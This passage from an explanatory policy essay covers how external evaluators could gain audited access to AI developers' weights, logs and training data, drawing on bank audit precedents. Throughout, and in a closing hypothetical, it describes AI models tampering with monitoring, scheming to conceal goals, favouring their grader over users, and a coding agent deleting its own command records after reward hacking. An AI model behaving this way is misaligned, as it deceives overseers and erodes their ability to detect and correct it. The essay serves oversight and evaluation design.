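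Random sampling, a common way to choose which logs to read, works well for frequent problems but can miss rare ones. Suppose a developer has logs of a million working sessions, and in 100 of them a model tampered with its monitoring. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance, but at five minutes per session, one reader would need well over a year to get through it. An evaluator would do better to run its own search over the whole log on the developer's machines, read everything the search flags, and then read a small random sample to find out what the search misses. The evaluator has to pick the sample, because a developer could leave out sessions that reflect badly on it.

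Sampling also depends on the log being complete. Brundage and colleagues propose checking this through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company had with the uses it recorded. If a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and the logs account for 92, the evaluator should ask about the other eight. Idle machines are the most likely explanation, but an undisclosed training run would leave the same gap. Compute accounting is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to rely on the company's word.

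### Training data

Training data helps explain why a model behaves as it does. An evaluator might find that an early version of a model is willing to deceive its trainers in a test. That result doesn't show whether the model deceived them during its actual training and was rewarded for it, which Apollo Research considers the more important question. The cause also affects the remedy. A developer can remove one faulty set of examples fairly easily, but a slight encouragement to cheat spread across hundreds of training tasks is much harder to find and correct.

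The relevant training data includes more than text from the internet. Much of a frontier model's later training consists of tasks, the model's attempts at them and the programs that grade those attempts. To understand the attempts, an evaluator must know a lot about the training method, including how the developer filters out bad attempts and what it rewards. Training data is therefore the hardest of the three assets to show safely, because the files are valuable in bulk and the explanation an evaluator needs to read them contains secrets short enough to state in a sentence.

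Apollo Research suggests a way for an evaluator to learn how common a problem is in a developer's dataset without seeing the data. The evaluator writes instructions for an AI grader, such as "score this example for whether it rewards the model for misleading its supervisor". The developer runs the grader over the whole dataset and returns the scores.

The method depends on good instructions for the grader, and evaluators will probably need to see some real examples to improve those instructions. The developer could show only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different graders disagree most. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer ran the grader on all the data. A digital fingerprint of the dataset, taken when training began, would let an evaluator check later that nobody had changed the files, but not that the developer had included all the data.

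An evaluator can also learn a lot from a small slice of the data. If mentions of pleasing the grader are rare in one checkpoint's output and constant in the next's, the cause is probably in the training data used between the two, and the developer can share only that data. Apollo Research also suggests practising on an old training run, whose secrets have lost some commercial value. Both are sensible ways to begin, but an evaluator that only ever sees old runs will learn little about the model the company is about to use.

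### When to look

A bank's auditor examines a service that is already running, but Apollo Research argues that AI evaluators should start while the developer is still training the model. Its concern is scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection in a final test only if it judges well when to act on those goals and outsiders cannot interpret its reasoning. Earlier in training, one or both of these conditions may not hold, so an intermediate checkpoint might reveal an intention that the finished model conceals.

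Some evidence suggests that relevant tendencies change during training. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

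Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has seen a competent schemer emerge in a real training run, so nobody knows which test would catch one. Apollo Research also intends to carry out these assessments itself and would benefit if they became standard. The argument for testing during training is still fairly strong, because it takes little of developers' time. Evaluators can examine checkpoints while training continues, whereas a final test can delay a release.

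The easiest form of checkpoint access could start immediately. The evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the transcripts. The developer would have to check the evaluator's code before running it inside its own systems. A better form lets the evaluator query each checkpoint directly through an interface, so that it can ask follow-up questions about strange answers.

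Evaluators also need to test models again after release. The UK AISI suggests doing so when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer makes a significant change such as giving the model web search, and when advances elsewhere let users get more capability from the model. The last case is easy to overlook because the developer may have changed nothing.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-up after serious incidents or major changes. They also list unannounced visits as an option. A surprise visit can show whether staff follow a security procedure, but it adds little to a test of the weights, because a developer can't quickly alter them to hide a problem.

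### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two scales try to turn these choices into standard packages. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe what the evaluator receives when it tests a model for dangerous abilities:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
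- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a much larger jump, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. They specify the auditor's access, how long the work takes, and how far the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | Model | Logs | Training data | Rough cost |
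|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box use of several versions, with word scores and written reasoning | None specified | Company's statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, with safeguards removable | Samples, and records of computing use | Selected parts | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Available | Several million dollars a year |
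| AAL-4 | Weights and the settings of models in use | Logs that reveal tampering, across all systems | Available for inspection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Even the largest are small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing, so cost is a poor reason to stop at AAL-1.

A higher access level does not always bring more assurance. An evaluator with AL3 access for two days, and no way to check that it had the right model, could offer little assurance, while one with AL1 access and several weeks might prove that the model helps with a cyberattack. A high access level therefore does not mean that the result was good, or even that the test was thorough.

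Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives this warning and discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that developers have promised to let evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' study show how full access can still produce misleading results. An evaluator could have reported a score of 0.99 in good faith, and the detector would still have missed many lies of a new kind.

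An evaluator needs to say what each piece of access allowed it to rule out. For example, it could report that it searched all internal sessions from March to June for attempts to disable monitoring, and that the search found 18 of the 20 attempts it had planted. Readers could then judge how much to trust a clean result, which they can't do if the evaluator says only that it had white-box access.

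### A worked set of terms

The following terms could go into a contract with an evaluator or, with changes, into a statute. The numbers are illustrative. The last column shows which terms have an equivalent in the bank rules.

| Term | Weights | Logs | Training data | Bank precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | Nobody receives the file; four vetted testers run experiments | Two named readers; others see search results | Two named readers; others see scores | Yes for skilled auditors; no for dividing the team |
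| Trigger | Major checkpoints, release, serious incident | Monthly sample, serious incident | Major new dataset, unexplained change between checkpoints | Yes for regular dates and incidents; no for stages of training |
| Notice | Five working days; none after an incident | None | Ten working days; two after an incident | Yes |
| Place | Developer's servers, through a controlled interface | Developer's offices and devices | Grader runs on developer's servers; examples read in its offices | Yes for visits; no for an interface to model internals |
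| Copying | No weights; up to 100 MB of results a day | Notes and up to 200 relevant entries, without personal data | Scores and totals only | Yes for relevant documents; no for a daily limit |
| Retention | Developer keeps tested versions for three years | Developer keeps logs for three years; evaluator deletes its copies after two | Developer keeps the data and its fingerprint for three years | No |
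| Record of evaluator's actions | Every command | Every search and entry opened | Every grader instruction and example opened | No |
| Disputes | Written reasons in two days, a mediator's decision in five, then the regulator | Same | Same | Yes for the public authority; no for the mediator |

Dividing the evaluation team has a precedent elsewhere in finance. Brundage and colleagues note that companies negotiating a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The same arrangement would let two evaluators read a developer's training method while their colleagues, who might later work for a rival, see only the results.

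The notice periods follow the bank rules on reasonable notice and its exceptions. Logs need the shortest notice, since someone could delete an entry in seconds. The notice for training data can be longer because the developer needs time to prepare the files, and the fingerprint would reveal any later change.

Bank practice offers less guidance on retention than on any other term. Amazon asked the Federal Reserve how long the Fed would keep documents, but a bank's audit clause doesn't require a cloud company to preserve last year's version of its service. An AI developer should have to preserve old versions of its models so that a second evaluator can check a disputed finding. Storing a terabyte for three years costs very little, though the developer would also have to keep the software that runs the model and protect the old weights as carefully as the new ones.

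The record of the evaluator's actions has no financial precedent either. The idea comes from computer security, where companies routinely log what each visitor opens. A third party should hold this record under seal, so that the developer cannot use it to study the tests, and open it only if there is evidence of a leak or misuse. The regulator could hold it in a statutory scheme, while the parties to a contract could name a security firm that works for neither of them.

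Suppose a monthly sample shows that a coding agent inside the company deleted the record of its own commands. This counts as a serious incident, so the evaluator can search the full logs and test the weights without giving notice. Its two log readers search every session on the developer's devices and find the same behaviour in 40 of them, all with model versions from April or later. The testers then run the March and April checkpoints through the controlled interface, and only the April version deletes its records.

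Nobody can explain the change between the two checkpoints, so the evaluator gives two working days' notice that it wants to examine the training data used between them. Within two days, the developer refuses in writing, explaining that the files would reveal which company supplies its programming tasks. The mediator accepts that the supplier's name is a trade secret but decides that the name is irrelevant to the question. The developer must therefore run a grader over the data to look for tasks that reward deleting records, and show the readers the 50 highest-scoring examples with the supplier's name removed. The readers find that the model had learned to empty the error log because a faulty grading program gave full marks whenever the log was empty.

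The evaluator can publish the cause, the number of sessions and the test that separated the two checkpoints, but it leaves without the weights, the dataset or the supplier's name. The developer can fix the grading program and retrain the model, and the evaluator can test the new version with the same prompts.

The terms are weakest if the developer ignores the mediator. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend escalating serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, then taking particularly serious or unresolved ones to a government body if that fails. An evaluator without a regulator behind it can't turn to a supervisor as a bank can, so it can only publish the refusal and draw a conclusion from it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without an adequate reason, and cite financial auditing standards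 as a precedent. In the example, the evaluator would report that it could not rule out that training had taught the model to hide its actions.
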